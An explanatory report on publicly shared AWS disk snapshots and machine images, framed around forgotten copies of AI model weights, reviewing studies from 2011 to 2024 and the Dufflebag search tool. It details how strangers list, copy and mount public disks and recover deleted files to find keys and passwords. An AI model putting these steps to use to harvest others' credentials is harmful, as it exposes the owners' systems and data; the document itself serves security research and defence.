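# Publicly exposed cloud snapshots and what they suggest about forgotten copies of AI model weights

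## What is a cloud snapshot, and how can a stranger come to read it?

A cloud snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual disk or a database as it stood at one moment. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider take snapshots to back up or move data, and the provider keeps each one until someone deletes it. An owner can share a snapshot with outsiders, and some have shared theirs with every customer of the same provider, in many cases apparently by accident. Security researchers have searched these public snapshots since 2011 and found working passwords, source code and customer records in them.

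The same exposure could in principle affect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

Most of the published searches concern Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, so AWS's terms and rules are the ones to know.

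### A server and its copies

A small online shop might run its website on one AWS server. The server is virtual, meaning that it is software running on a machine in an Amazon data centre. Its disk is virtual too. AWS calls this disk a volume and provides it through a service called Elastic Block Store (EBS). According to the AWS user manual page *Amazon EBS volumes*, a customer can use a volume like a physical hard drive, and it persists whether or not the server is running. The shop's volume holds the operating system, the website's code, its settings and its logs.

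An engineer might take a snapshot before upgrading a website's software, in case the upgrade breaks the site. If the upgrade fails, she can use the snapshot to create a new volume, which, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots*, begins as "an exact replica" of the old one. If the upgrade works, she no longer needs the snapshot, but it stays where it is. AWS's *Amazon EBS Snapshots* describes a scheduling tool that creates backups and deletes outdated ones by rule, but those schedules don't cover a snapshot made by hand.

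Keeping a snapshot is also cheap. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives the example of a 200 GiB volume that holds 50 GiB of data (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The first snapshot takes up 50 GiB. If the owner then changes 20 GiB of the data and adds another 10 GiB, the second snapshot takes up only 30 GiB. It can still restore the whole disk because it refers back to the first snapshot for the unchanged data. Deleting an old snapshot may therefore save no money, because AWS keeps any data that a later one relies on.

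Some months later, the shop is busier and needs a second server exactly like the first, so the engineer makes a machine image, a template from which AWS can start a new server. AWS calls this an Amazon Machine Image, or AMI. According to Schwarzkopf's *Discover secrets in public AMIs*, an image contains the operating system, the configuration files, the software and the relevant data. It carries copies of the server's disks, so much of what is true of a snapshot is also true of an image. The practical difference is that a snapshot yields a disk, which the holder must attach to another machine, while an image starts up as a working server.

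The shop's orders and customer records are stored separately, in a managed database, which AWS runs and maintains for the shop. The main service of this kind is Amazon RDS. A database snapshot is a saved copy of a managed database. According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, RDS backs up the entire database instance rather than the individual databases inside it, so if the shop keeps its staff records on the same instance as its orders, a single snapshot contains both.

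### Private, shared and public

Each of these copies starts out private, so only the account that made it can use it. According to AWS's *New – Block Public Sharing of Amazon EBS Snapshots*, disk snapshots have been private by default since EBS snapshots were introduced in 2008, and sharing them became possible in 2009. For a copy to be exposed, someone, or a script that someone wrote, therefore has to share it.

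The owner can share a snapshot with specific outside accounts by entering each account's 12-digit number, or make it public, which lets every AWS account copy it or create a volume from it. AWS warns in its manual that either choice gives others access to all of the data on the snapshot. Frichette notes in *Loot Public EBS Snapshots* that EBS lacks the finer access rules that some other AWS services have, so an owner cannot attach further conditions to a public snapshot.

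An engineer might, for example, want to share a disk with a contractor. The proper way is to ask for the contractor's account number and enter it, but choosing "Public" takes one click and also gives the contractor access. It is hard to tell from outside whether many exposures begin this way. However, AWS rates public disk snapshots "critical" in *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon EC2*, a catalogue of automated security checks, and says the decision to publish was typically "made in error or without a complete understanding of the implications".

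Some snapshots are public on purpose. Software vendors publish snapshots containing trial versions and test data, and when AWS introduced sharing for database snapshots, it recommended the public setting for sharing data sets and research results. A researcher who wants to count the snapshots exposed by mistake therefore has to separate them from the intentional ones.

Anyone with an AWS account can read a public snapshot. Bishop Fox's *Dufflebag*, in which the security firm introduced a tool for searching public disk snapshots, describes them as available to "anyone on the internet", which is slightly too broad. The account requirement offers very little protection, since anyone with an email address and a payment card can open one. But a public snapshot has no web page, so a browser cannot open it and a search engine will not index it. A company that looks for its own leaks with ordinary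 web searches will therefore never find its snapshots.

### How a stranger finds one

Frichette notes that for much of AWS, an outsider who wants to exploit an exposed resource usually has to learn its identifier first, which protects many of these resources in practice. Public disk snapshots don't have this protection because AWS provides a list of them.

Any account can use an ordinary feature of AWS to list the snapshots it has permission to use. According to AWS's *DescribeSnapshots*, the list includes the account's own snapshots, those that other accounts have specifically shared with it, and all public ones. Each entry gives the owner's account number, the date, the size of the disk and any description the owner wrote. If the shop's engineer made her snapshot public, a stranger could see it listed as "web server before upgrade". The stranger could also filter the list by owner to look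 for a particular target's snapshots.

Machine images and database snapshots have their own lists. Public images appear in a catalogue under the heading "Community AMIs", according to AWS's *Make your AMI publicly available for use in Amazon EC2*. An image can eventually drop out of the catalogue. By default, AWS marks public images as deprecated two years after their creation, and if nobody then starts a server from one for six months or more, AWS eventually withdraws its public status. For databases, the RDS control panel has a tab marked "Public". According to AWS's *Sharing public snapshots for Amazon RDS*, this tab shows only other people's snapshots, so an owner can't use it to check whether her own are exposed.

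All these lists are divided by Region, a separate geographic area of AWS's cloud such as Frankfurt or Northern Virginia. A snapshot stays in the Region where its owner made it unless someone copies it to another. A stranger who wants everything has to repeat the request in each Region, which is a small obstacle. ramimac.me's *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (2024) describes a short script that went through 28 Regions in turn for one type of database. The division probably hampers owners more, because a company that does all its business in Frankfurt has little reason to check for snapshots an employee once left in Sydney.

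The same post on ramimac.me gives two conditions for research of this kind. Customers must be able to make the resource public, and outsiders must be able to list the public ones. According to the post, where both conditions hold, "customers will leak data". The conditions also help in judging any other data store, since a badly protected copy that appears on no list is much harder to find by chance.

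Frichette mentions tens of thousands of public disk snapshots in an undated guide, while Bishop Fox mentions hundreds of thousands. Both figures include any that vendors published on purpose.

After picking a snapshot, the stranger copies it into his own account, creates a volume from the copy, attaches the volume to a server he rents and reads the files. These steps are routine for one disk, but Bishop Fox complains that repeating them for very many disks is laborious, because any step can fail for no clear reason and EBS has no search function. The original snapshot doesn't change, and the stranger pays for the storage and server he uses, so the copying doesn't show up on the owner's bill. If the owner later makes the snapshot private, other strangers can no longer copy it, but the first stranger still has his copy.

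### What a whole disk gives away

A snapshot contains everything on the disk, including things its owner never meant to share and may not have known were there. Bishop Fox's searches turned up passwords, application source code and the private keys that administrators use to log in to servers. Someone with a copy of the disk can sometimes even recover files that the owner deleted before making the snapshot. Many of these items matter mainly because they give access to other systems. For example, the shop's web server has to log in to the database, and if its settings file holds the database password, anyone who can read a copy of the disk gets that password too.

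Reading a snapshot also bypasses the network defences of the server it came from. A firewall controls who can connect to a running machine over the network, but the stranger reads a copy of the disk on his own machine and never connects to the original. Bishop Fox found sensitive data from "internal-only" systems, servers that their owners had deliberately kept off the internet. An owner might well be more careless with the disk of such a server, reasonably but mistakenly assuming that nobody outside can read it.

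File permissions and login passwords don't protect a snapshot either, because the running operating system enforces them, and that system isn't running when the disk is attached to someone else's machine. On a running server, normally only the administrator can open the file where Linux stores scrambled login passwords, but Bishop Fox shows a sample from many thousands of copies of that file. Database passwords can also be bypassed. The researcher at ramimac.me read a public database snapshot by restoring it in his own account and setting a new master password.

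### What encryption prevents

Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the key can read it. AWS unscrambles the data as the server reads it, so the shop's server would work just as before with an encrypted volume, and encryption would not stop an intruder who had broken into the running server. It does, however, change how copies of the volume can be shared.

AWS currently lets owners make a disk snapshot public only if it is unencrypted. An owner can still share an encrypted snapshot with named accounts if she encrypted it with a key she manages herself and shares that key as well. If she used the default key that AWS manages for her, she cannot share the snapshot with anyone. Similarly, a machine image cannot be made public if it includes an encrypted volume or a snapshot of one. In RDS, customers can make public only unencrypted manual snapshots, which are the ones they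 take themselves rather than automatic backups. AWS's *Sharing encrypted snapshots* states that encrypted snapshots from Aurora, another of Amazon's managed databases, cannot be made public either.

An owner who encrypts everything therefore prevents her staff from making snapshots public. She can also do this directly with a newer setting named block public access. But AWS's *How do I turn on automatic encryption for new Amazon EBS volumes* confirms that new volumes are unencrypted unless the customer asks for encryption or turns it on as a default, which she must do Region by Region. The default affects only what she creates afterwards. An old unencrypted snapshot stays that way, and AWS provides no direct way to encrypt it in place. The owner can make an encrypted copy, but the original can still be made public until she deletes it, and she can only do that if she knows it exists.

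Since 16 February 2026, AWS has encrypted every new Aurora cluster by default, according to *Amazon Aurora now supports Server-Side Encryption by default* (2026). Existing clusters are unchanged. This may not end public Aurora snapshots. The announcement does not mention sharing, and in sample output on AWS's database blog, a cluster with the new default still shows "false" in the field for encrypted storage, while a separate field shows the new kind of encryption. If the ban on publicly sharing encrypted snapshots depends on the older field, customers can still make snapshots of these clusters public.

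## What did the 2019 DEF CON study of public disk snapshots find?

Ben Morris, an analyst at Bishop Fox, spent about two months searching public disk snapshots on AWS. He presented the results on 9 August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He confirmed 50 exposures in one Region and estimated 750 to 1,250 across all Regions. The disks held private keys, administrators' passwords, source code and personal data, and some belonged to large companies.

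Much bigger numbers circulated alongside the talk, including "hundreds of thousands" in its abstract. They are easy to confuse with what Morris measured.

### Earlier warnings and counts

Soon after AWS introduced snapshot sharing, Alestic's *Hidden Dangers in Creating Public EBS Snapshots on EC2* (2009) warned that a public snapshot may still contain files its owner had deleted. To demonstrate this, the blog's author saved the code for a $100 gift certificate on a disk, deleted the file, published a snapshot of the disk and invited readers to race to claim the money.

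A Croatian consulting company searched other people's snapshots before Morris did, and TechTarget's *Public snapshots pose significant Amazon EBS security risks* credits it with first drawing attention to the problem. One of its clients had been sharing snapshots of servers that ran Jenkins, a program for building and testing software. The consultants thought this was risky, so they checked whether anyone else did it and quickly found more than 30 public Jenkins snapshots. They then automated and widened the search. Duo, a security firm, names the company as NTEH and says its finds included genome sequences in snapshots owned by leading US universities, keys belonging to a Fortune 100 company, and the source code of proprietary applications.

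Duo also supplied the best count of public snapshots from this period. For Duo's *Beyond S3*, published in May 2018, the consultant Scott Piper went through AWS's lists and found 116,386 public disk snapshots from 3,213 accounts. He did not try to judge which ones their owners had meant to publish. For the 2019 study, Morris looked at what was on the disks to try to find snapshots that had been made public by mistake.

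### How Morris searched

Morris wrote a program to automate the steps a stranger would have to take for each disk, from listing the public snapshots to attaching a copied disk to a rented server. It then searched the files for anything that looked like a secret, and Morris checked the results by hand. According to TechCrunch, which spoke to him before the talk, he deleted the data after validating each snapshot.

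The project cost him a few hundred dollars in AWS charges, or less than about $20 for each of the 50 confirmed exposures. He said the program was also fast enough to copy a disk that was public for only a couple of minutes.

Checking by hand matters because a program can recognise the format of a private key but can't easily tell whose key it is. The key might open a hospital's database, or come from a software vendor's demonstration disk and open nothing. Neither TechCrunch nor tl;dr sec's *Post Hacker Summer Camp*, a security newsletter that summarised the talk, explains what evidence Morris needed to count an exposure as confirmed.

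Morris told TechCrunch that he did not use any of the credentials or sensitive data he found, because doing so would have been unlawful. He therefore can't have tested whether the passwords worked, and "confirmed" seems to mean that he looked at the disk and judged that it held something its owner would not have wanted to publish. Some of the passwords and keys may already have been out of date, so his count of 50 is hard to compare with the results of researchers who tested the keys they found and counted only those that still worked.

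Both accounts also omit the number of disks he opened, so the fraction of public snapshots that leaked something can't be calculated. Bishop Fox gave one indirect clue when it later published its search tool and mentioned many thousands of Linux password files. Practically every Linux disk has such a file, even if no one has ever set a password on it, so the number is better evidence that the firm's program read thousands of disks than that thousands of disks leaked anything.

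### What was on the disks

tl;dr sec lists application keys, private keys for logging in to servers, administrators' credentials, personal information, source code and VPN settings. The owners included large healthcare providers and technology companies. The firm's press release, Bishop Fox (2019), adds encryption keys and "a set of root credentials". It doesn't explain what these were for. "Root" could mean the owner's login for an entire AWS account, which would let the holder read or delete everything in it, or just the administrator of a single Linux server.

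The VPN settings show how one disk can lead to others. A VPN is an encrypted connection that lets employees reach their company's internal network from outside. Anyone with the right settings and keys can connect as if they were an employee. Morris said the settings he found could have let him tunnel into a corporate network, but he didn't try, so it is unknown whether they still worked or whether the company had a second check.

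Morris counted a government contractor's snapshot among his most damaging finds. He didn't name the contractor, which stored data for US federal agencies. TechCrunch quotes him as saying the company bragged on its website about holding this data, and explains that he meant material ranging from intercepted Islamic State messages to border-crossing records.

The article establishes that the contractor had a public snapshot and advertised holding such data, but not that he found those messages on the disk. The snapshot might have contained the intelligence itself, credentials for the systems that stored it, or neither. Any of these would worry the agencies concerned, but only the first would mean that the intelligence itself was open to every AWS customer.

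### How 50 became 750 to 1,250

TechCrunch gives only the top of Morris's estimate, "as many as 1,250", while tl;dr sec gives the full range. Neither shows the calculation, but it is easy to run backwards:

- 750 ÷ 50 = 15
- 1,250 ÷ 50 = 25

So Morris supposed that AWS as a whole had 15 to 25 times as many exposures as the Region he had searched. AWS (2019) put its total at 22 Regions on 29 July 2019, eleven days before the talk. Morris most likely multiplied his figure of 50 by roughly the number of Regions, which would give 1,100, and gave a range because he knew the result was rough.

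That method works only if the Region he searched had about an average number of exposures. The total is 50 divided by that Region's share of all exposures, and Morris's range corresponds to a share of between 4% and about 7%. A share of 25% would make the total 200, and a share of 1% would make it 5,000.

Regions probably differ in how many exposures they have. Multiplying by 22 assumes that even Bahrain, which had been in operation for less than two weeks, had 50. For a rough comparison, a 2024 search described on ramimac.me looked for public DocumentDB snapshots across 28 Regions and found 52, all in six Regions. DocumentDB is only one product and 52 is a small number, so disk snapshots may well be spread more evenly. Still, multiplying the count from one of those six Regions by 28 would have given a badly inflated total.

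Neither account of the talk names the Region Morris searched. If he chose a busy one, as a researcher looking for leaks might well do, his estimate is too high. But his count of 50 includes only the exposures he had confirmed by hand. If he hadn't covered the whole Region, or if his program missed some disks, even the figure for that Region is too low.

The estimate is reasonable as an order-of-magnitude guess, but neither end of the range deserves much weight. The ramimac.me list of earlier studies of this kind gives Morris's result simply as 50 confirmed exposures in a single Region.

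### The bigger numbers

The talk's abstract, titled *More Keys than the Janitor*, tells readers that EBS has a public mode and that "hundreds of thousands of others" apparently didn't know this either, because they were exposing secrets. That can't be a literal count of people or customers. Duo had found only 3,213 accounts with any public disk snapshots fifteen months earlier, so the number would have had to grow more than sixtyfold.

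The figure is more plausible as a count of snapshots. Duo counted 116,386, and that number might have passed 200,000 by August 2019, although Carnal0wnage's *WeirdAAL update* (2020), a blog post by a security tester who tried the technique in May 2020, mentions only "tens of thousands". But a count of all public snapshots includes many that their owners published on purpose. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, accounted for 53,636 of the snapshots in Duo's count, nearly half.

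A developer on one Linux project explained on GitHub why the project would want its snapshots to be public. Users may want to copy the project's machine images, for example to bring an old image to a new Region, and for that they need access to the snapshot behind the image. Making an image public does not automatically give them that access, which is also why Security Café's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024), a later search of public machine images, puts its overlap with Morris's work at under 5%. Morris's results therefore don't show how many secrets were in public images.

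Duo's figures can also be used to roughly check Morris's estimate. Of the 3,213 accounts, 79% had just one public snapshot and 97% had fewer than ten. Even if every account with two to nine snapshots had nine, the 97% would have published only about 8,000 between them. The other 108,000 or so must have come from the remaining 3%, or about 100 accounts.

An account that publishes hundreds of snapshots probably does so on purpose, as Ubuntu does. An account with one or two seems more likely to have published them by accident. If that is right, most of the mistakes in 2018 were among the 8,000 or fewer snapshots from small publishers, and an estimate of 750 to 1,250 exposures is believable. About a tenth or more of those snapshots would then have held something sensitive. The comparison is loose because the two counts are more than a year apart, Morris may have counted several snapshots from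 one company as a single exposure, and large publishers can also make mistakes.

Bishop Fox wrote in the press release that the public mode had exposed the secrets of "thousands of people and companies" who had set up their accounts wrongly, but Morris's own upper estimate was 1,250 exposures. The number of owners could reach thousands only if the true total were well above his range and nearly every exposure belonged to a different owner, or if most of the accounts in Duo's count had published snapshots by mistake. Nothing in the reports of the talk supports either possibility. The phrase may just be a loose description of the same data.

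### Was it a flaw, and what did Amazon do?

EBS was working as AWS intended. The press release suggested otherwise by announcing that Bishop Fox had "discovered a flaw" in EBS and quoting Morris calling the problem a vulnerability.

AWS built public sharing deliberately. Its launch announcement, *Shared Snapshots for EC2's Elastic Block Store Volumes*, lists public sharing among the new options and suggests that professors might share reference data with a class and developers might share test environments with teammates. Alestic's author, who was offering a prize to the first person to recover a deleted file from a public snapshot, explicitly declined to call the problem a security flaw in Amazon's service and described it as a risk for people who don't understand how snapshots work. In the press release, Bishop Fox advised customers to tick the box to encrypt their disks, a setting they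 can change without any repair by AWS.

A better argument for Bishop Fox's side is that AWS let customers make a serious mistake with a single click. The word "public" may also have misled people. Duo, writing about database snapshots, suggests that some customers thought the setting shared a snapshot only within their own organisation. If so, they selected the option they meant to select and got a result they would never have chosen. A company can reasonably be criticised for that design even if it works as documented.

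In a short reply to TechCrunch, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company had notified customers who had set their snapshots to public, and had advised them to take a snapshot offline "if the setting was unintentional". The spokesperson did not dispute Morris's estimate or give another figure. Amazon also treated the decision as the customer's, which makes some sense, because AWS could not have closed every public snapshot without breaking Ubuntu's and many others that people were using.

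AWS had sent similar notices before. Duo gave AWS its data in early 2018 and delayed publication for about three months while AWS contacted customers. In its post, Duo thanks AWS for reaching out to those with exposed database snapshots "and other resources", but doesn't say whether these included disk snapshots. Carnal0wnage reported tens of thousands of public snapshots in 2020, but most of them could have been made public deliberately, so we can't tell from that count whether the 2019 notices worked.

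### Dufflebag

Morris promised to release his code but told TechCrunch that he was first giving companies a couple of weeks to go through their disks. Bishop Fox set up the code repository on 20 August 2019, eleven days after the talk, and had released the tool, which it named Dufflebag, by May 2020, when Carnal0wnage linked to it. The firm said it had used the delay partly to let the affected owners deal with their snapshots and partly to polish the interface.

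Publishing a tool like Dufflebag helps attackers as well as owners. The argument for publishing it is that the method was already simple and other people could work it out, as NTEH had shown. An owner with no security team, however, was unlikely to build a search program just to check her own snapshots. Dufflebag mostly reduced the labour, because it handles the copying, attaching and cleaning up that make reading many disks tedious.

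It decides which files to keep in three stages, which Bishop Fox sets out in the instructions for the tool:

1. It discards files whose names are on lists of uninteresting ones, mainly files that come with many ordinary systems. Bishop Fox accepts that a secret might occasionally be in one of these.
2. It compares the names of the remaining files with a pattern for sensitive ones. These include the Linux file of scrambled passwords and the log of commands that a user has typed, which is useful to an intruder because people sometimes type a password as part of a command.
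3. It reads the contents of files one line at a time, looking for text in the form of a private key, a password or an AWS key.

Dufflebag copies whatever it finds into the user's own storage. Each saved file's name includes the original file name, a fingerprint calculated from the contents and the identifier of the volume it came from. Identical files have the same fingerprint, which helps the user recognize duplicates, since the same file can appear on many disks.

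This design makes the search fast, but the program finds only what someone has told it to look for. A customer list with an ordinary name and no passwords would probably get through all three stages unnoticed, however sensitive it was. Morris may have used similar rules for the study, since the press release gives his system the same name. If he did, his 50 exposures lean towards disks with recognisable credentials on them.

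By default, the tool looks at only 20 snapshots so a first attempt doesn't run up a large bill. Users must remove that limit to search a whole Region, and must set up a separate copy of the tool for each additional Region. It can spread the work over more servers if the user allows it. The code was last changed in April 2023, but Bishop Fox still had the tool on its website in 2026. Carnal0wnage also wrote a simpler add-on for another program. The add-on lists the public snapshots of any given AWS account without opening them.

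Bishop Fox recommends that a company run Dufflebag on everyone's public snapshots, replacing the standard search terms with its own name or web address. A company that finds one of its own snapshots should make it private, replace every password and key on it, and find out how it became public, since the same internal process might publish another. It should also assume that someone has already read the snapshot, because there is no good way to check.

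The AWS control panel lists public snapshots, but a company can easily recognise only those from accounts it knows about, so searching the contents of the disks can reveal copies it would otherwise miss. Bishop Fox is concerned about "shadow IT", meaning systems that employees or departments have set up without telling the people responsible for security. If a developer once opened an AWS account on a personal card and made a public snapshot of a company server there, the company wouldn't recognise the account number in the list, and searching the disks for its own name might be the only way to learn of the copy.

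## What have scans of public machine images found since 2011?

Morris's 2019 search missed most public machine images, because publishing an image does not usually publish the snapshot behind it. Two academic groups searched the images themselves in 2010 and 2011, and each found slightly more than one Amazon access key for every 100 images. A much larger project, published in 2024, found 121 keys that still worked, about 20 of which gave full control of an Amazon account. Follow-up scans found ten working secrets on Microsoft's cloud and none on Google's.

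An access key works like a username and password for a program. It consists of an identifier and a secret, and anyone who has both can send commands to AWS as the owner. All of these scans looked for Amazon keys, so the keys are the easiest finding to compare.

### Two university studies

In 2011 the public catalogue was small enough for a university group to search a good part of it. In *AmazonIA*, Bugiel, Nürnberger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,225 of the 9,864 free Linux images for less than $20, with AWS's free allowance for new customers covering most of the work. They estimated that scanning all of them would have cost about $1,550 and that 70 servers could have done it in less than a day.

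For most images, their program started a server, detached its disk and attached it to a second server, which searched for file names usually associated with keys and passwords. Because the program read the disk directly, it could open images whose publishers had turned off logins to keep their software secret. The researchers then checked promising finds by hand, such as a folder of source code.

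Of the 1,225 images, 1,100 were disk-backed, meaning that AWS starts a server from the image by copying a stored disk. Half of these came from Northern Virginia and half from Ireland:

| Finding | Northern Virginia (550 images) | Ireland (550 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon access keys | 12 | 2 |
| Logins for source-code repositories | 4 | 3 |
| Users' private keys | 14 | 5 |
| Servers' private keys | 205 | 122 |
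| Publisher's own login left in place | 253 | 93 |

The first three rows are secrets that could give a thief access to the publisher's other systems. A server's private key proves its identity to people who connect to it, so a thief could use one to impersonate the server. The last row is mainly a danger to other customers. The publisher had left the public half of their own login key on those images, so they could log in to any server someone else started from one. Almost a third of the images had this kind of back door, which is different from leaking a secret.

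Images in Northern Virginia held six times as many Amazon keys as the same number of images in Ireland, where the researchers found two. That is a very small count, but the choice of images can't explain it, since the researchers opened 550 of Ireland's roughly 558 free disk-backed Linux images. These numbers are eight years older than Morris's and come from images rather than snapshots, but they are another reason to doubt that his count for one Region represents the others.

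The other 125 images were of an older kind that AWS kept as packaged files. They account for the remaining six of the study's 20 Amazon keys, or almost five per 100 images. The keys were there partly because owners had to put an access key on a running server before packaging it, and the packaging copied the key along with everything else. On the disk-backed images, the publishers had used their keys to reach other Amazon services and, according to Bugiel and colleagues, forgot to delete them.

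Until AWS introduced finer controls in September 2010, customers had to use a single key for all AWS services, and many seemed not to have switched. The researchers calculated that a thief with one key could run up more than $3,000 a day in server charges.

They also found logins for seven private source-code repositories. Businesses ran most of these repositories, and the copies stored in the images contained administrators' passwords written into the code. One machine image held a photograph of its owner with a badge showing his name and employer.

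They pointed out that an attacker could do better than they had by starting with inexperienced publishers, meaning those with only a few images or with images named "backup" or "test". The attacker could then use the first stolen keys to pay for the rest of the search. The 2024 project chose its targets in much the same way but paid for its search with its own money.

For *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service* (2012), Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues used a program that tried to analyse all 9,650 images in Amazon's data centres in Europe, Singapore and the eastern and western United States between November 2010 and May 2011. It succeeded with 5,303 of them. The program started a server from each image, logged in and ran 24 tests, so it couldn't analyse an image if the server didn't start or no login worked. Windows images failed most often, because Amazon's service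 supplied no valid username and password for 45% of them.

The 5,303 images held 67 Amazon keys and 56 private keys for logging in to other servers. Of the private keys, 54 had no passphrase, so anyone who copied them could use them immediately. The researchers did not use any of the sensitive data they extracted, so they did not learn how many of the keys still worked.

The researchers found 74 passwords and other credentials in logs of typed commands, which were on 612 images and totaled 158,354 lines. Of these, 54 were less serious because they were for something on the image itself, such as a local database, which a stranger with a copy of the disk could often read anyway. The other 20 were for outside systems, including 13 databases on other machines.

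Also in 2011, another group announced AMIexposed, a tool that would check an image for Amazon keys, in the listing for its DerbyCon talk *Get Off of My Cloud*. After hearing from Balduzzi and colleagues, AWS contacted the affected customers and made images private when it could not reach the owner quickly. In its *Reminder about safely sharing and using public AMIs*, AWS urged publishers to search their images thoroughly for important credentials and remove them before sharing them, but deleting a key did not always erase it from the image.

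### How deleted files came back

Alestic's gift-certificate race had shown in 2009 that a stranger could recover a deleted file from one public snapshot. Balduzzi and his co-authors measured how common the problem was across public images. It arises in three steps:

1. A disk stores the contents of files in small units called blocks, and the operating system keeps track of which blocks are in use. When the owner deletes a file, the system marks the file's blocks as free but doesn't erase them. The contents stay on the disk until another file happens to overwrite them.
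2. The owner makes an image of the disk. A program that copies one file at a time takes only the files that still exist and leaves the free blocks behind. A program that copies one block at a time takes the free blocks too, with whatever they contain.
3. A stranger starts a server from the image and runs an ordinary file-recovery tool. The tool looks for traces of deleted files and puts together whatever contents have survived in the free blocks.

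At the time, AWS customers could make an image in four ways. Three of them, including making it from a snapshot, copied block by block.

Balduzzi and colleagues picked 1,100 Linux images at random from the four areas and ran a recovery tool on each. The tool recovered files from 98% of the images, with between 6 and more than 40,000 files per image. The files totaled 28.3 GB. To protect the owners' privacy, the researchers did not open the files or move them off the servers, and only used a program to identify each file's type.

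The recovered files included 33,011 from users' home folders, 336 Microsoft Office documents, 232 private login keys and 293 Amazon keys and certificates. The researchers recovered more than four times as many deleted Amazon credentials as they had found in ordinary files, from about a fifth as many images. The comparison is rough because the larger number includes certificates and may include several copies of the same key. But it suggests that many publishers had tried to clean up their images before publishing and didn't know they had failed.

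The 98% figure counts every image from which the tool recovered anything at all, and six deleted files could easily all be unimportant temporary ones. The paper gives no figure for how many images yielded a key, so the 293 could have come from a few very careless publishers.

The researchers also recovered 8,996 files from one of Amazon's own official images. They reported the problem to AWS in June 2011, and AWS was working on a way to prevent this kind of recovery when they wrote the paper.

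Disk-backed images have become more common since 2011, when they made up only about 31% of the free Linux images that Bugiel and colleagues counted. By the end of 2023 almost all images were disk-backed, at least among those from outside Amazon and its marketplace. AWS makes these images from snapshots, which copy the free blocks too, so an owner who wants to keep deleted data out has to overwrite the free space first or build the image from a clean disk. The later scans searched only the files that still existed, so they would have missed any secrets in deleted ones.

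### From thousands of images to millions

Duo counted 711,598 public images on AWS in 2018, more than 70 times as many as in 2011. Much of the growth came from large publishers. A couple of accounts shared more than 100,000 images each. Of the 20,952 accounts with a public image, 51% had only one. Duo did not look inside the images. Dolev Farhi looked inside public images in 2021, but Security Café describes his search as limited to one Region and certain keywords.

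AWS CloudQuarry is a project by the security blog Security Café. One of the project's two researchers was reviewing a client's cloud settings when he noticed that several of the client's images were public. He asked to look inside them, but the client refused. He never learned what they contained, so he and his colleague set out to see what other companies had exposed.

In December 2023 the pair listed every public image in 27 Regions. There were 3,173,232 of them, and the list alone came to 11 GB. They then cut it down in five steps:

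| What they removed | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Images sold or offered through Amazon's marketplace | about 1.6 million | about 1.5 million |
| Amazon's own images | about 500,000 | about 1 million |
| Images of the older, packaged kind | about 5,000 | just under 1 million |
| Images from accounts with more than 50 | 970,481 | 27,858 |
| Images with more than three disks, or a disk over 200 GB | 1,080 | 26,778 |

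The scan targeted 26,778 images, or 0.84% of the catalogue, and the article gives no count of how many the program managed to open. Many people think the scan covered all 3.1 million images, and the project's publicity encourages this. The abstract for the DEF CON talk by Security Café's researchers describes them as "digging in 3.1 million AMIs for secrets".

Most of the exclusions make sense. Thousands of customers use a marketplace image every day, so somebody would probably have noticed a working key in it. When the researchers drew 1,000 images at random from the full list, 41% belonged to a single account, and scanning every image from such a large vendor would have wasted money.

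The limit of 50 images per account caused most of the exclusions, and the researchers call it a trade-off. They reasoned that nobody would accidentally publish more than about two images in every Region. That is probably right for someone using the control panel, but a badly written backup script could publish one image a night and pass 50 in less than two months. The scan would have skipped that account, even though it might be among the worst exposures on AWS. The scan also assumed that Amazon's own images were safe, although the 2011 researchers had recovered thousands of deleted files from one.

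### What CloudQuarry found

The researchers considered copying the snapshot behind each image, but hardly any of those snapshots were public. Logging in to servers started from the images didn't work either, because the software on many of them was too old. So they used essentially the same method as Bugiel's group, moving each new server's disk to another server and searching it there. According to the DEF CON abstract, they had started without references to existing work, so they seem to have reinvented the method, and other people presumably could too.

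The researchers searched by file name because reading every file would have taken too long. One popular secret-finding program needed 10 to 15 minutes for an 8 GB disk, and at 10 minutes each, 26,778 images would have taken one server about six months. The researchers skipped files over about 25 MB and collected settings files, login keys and Git repositories. They also saved a list of nearly all the other file names on each disk for possible later use.

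A Git repository stores code along with its earlier versions, so a key that a programmer has deleted from the code usually remains in the history. The scan collected 500 GB of data, more than 400 GB of which was Git repositories. It found over 100 working Amazon keys in the repositories and a little over 60 in settings files.

The researchers tested each key by using it to ask AWS whose it was, a request that changes nothing in the account. After removing duplicates, they had 121 working keys. Their article gives the number of root keys, which allow full control of an account, as 20 in one place and 18 in another, without explaining the difference. A root key's value to a thief depends on what the account is used for, and the researchers did not investigate the accounts enough to tell whether they ran a company's main systems or were only used for testing.

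The program that searched the Git repositories flagged 105,322 pieces of text as Amazon credentials, but testing found only slightly more than 100 working keys. The rest would have included repeats of the same key in different versions of a file, keys their owners had since cancelled, and text that merely looked like a key.

The researchers tested only about half of the other kinds of secret. They found at least ten working keys for Stripe, a payment company, and at least ten for GitHub and GitLab, where companies store source code. One of the GitLab keys gave access to the private code of a large financial-technology company. One of the Stripe accounts held $31,717.08.

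The owners the researchers could identify included universities and companies in telecommunications, health research and satellite navigation. Few replied to the researchers' messages. The scanning took at least 14 days and cost a little over $500, well below an early estimate of $10,000.

### Microsoft's and Google's clouds

A colleague, Stefan Tita, then tried the same thing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure had about 52,000 public images in its marketplace, where Microsoft validates the providers, and about 6,000 "community images", which anyone can share. Tita left out the well-known providers and scanned 10,000 marketplace images and 5,000 community images. The scan took nine days and cost about €90.

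He found seven Amazon access keys, one with administrator access, two GitHub tokens, and one token for SendGrid, an email delivery service. He also found many database passwords and login keys that he could not test. None of the providers he contacted replied.

Seven keys in 15,000 images is about a tenth of the rate on AWS, but the two samples are different. Two-thirds of Tita's images came from the marketplace, while Security Café excluded all marketplace images before scanning. Tita doesn't say which group the seven keys came from. If they were all in community images, the rate for those would be 0.14 per 100, about a third of the AWS figure. People who rent servers from Microsoft also have less reason to keep Amazon keys on them, so counting Amazon keys probably makes Azure look better than it is.

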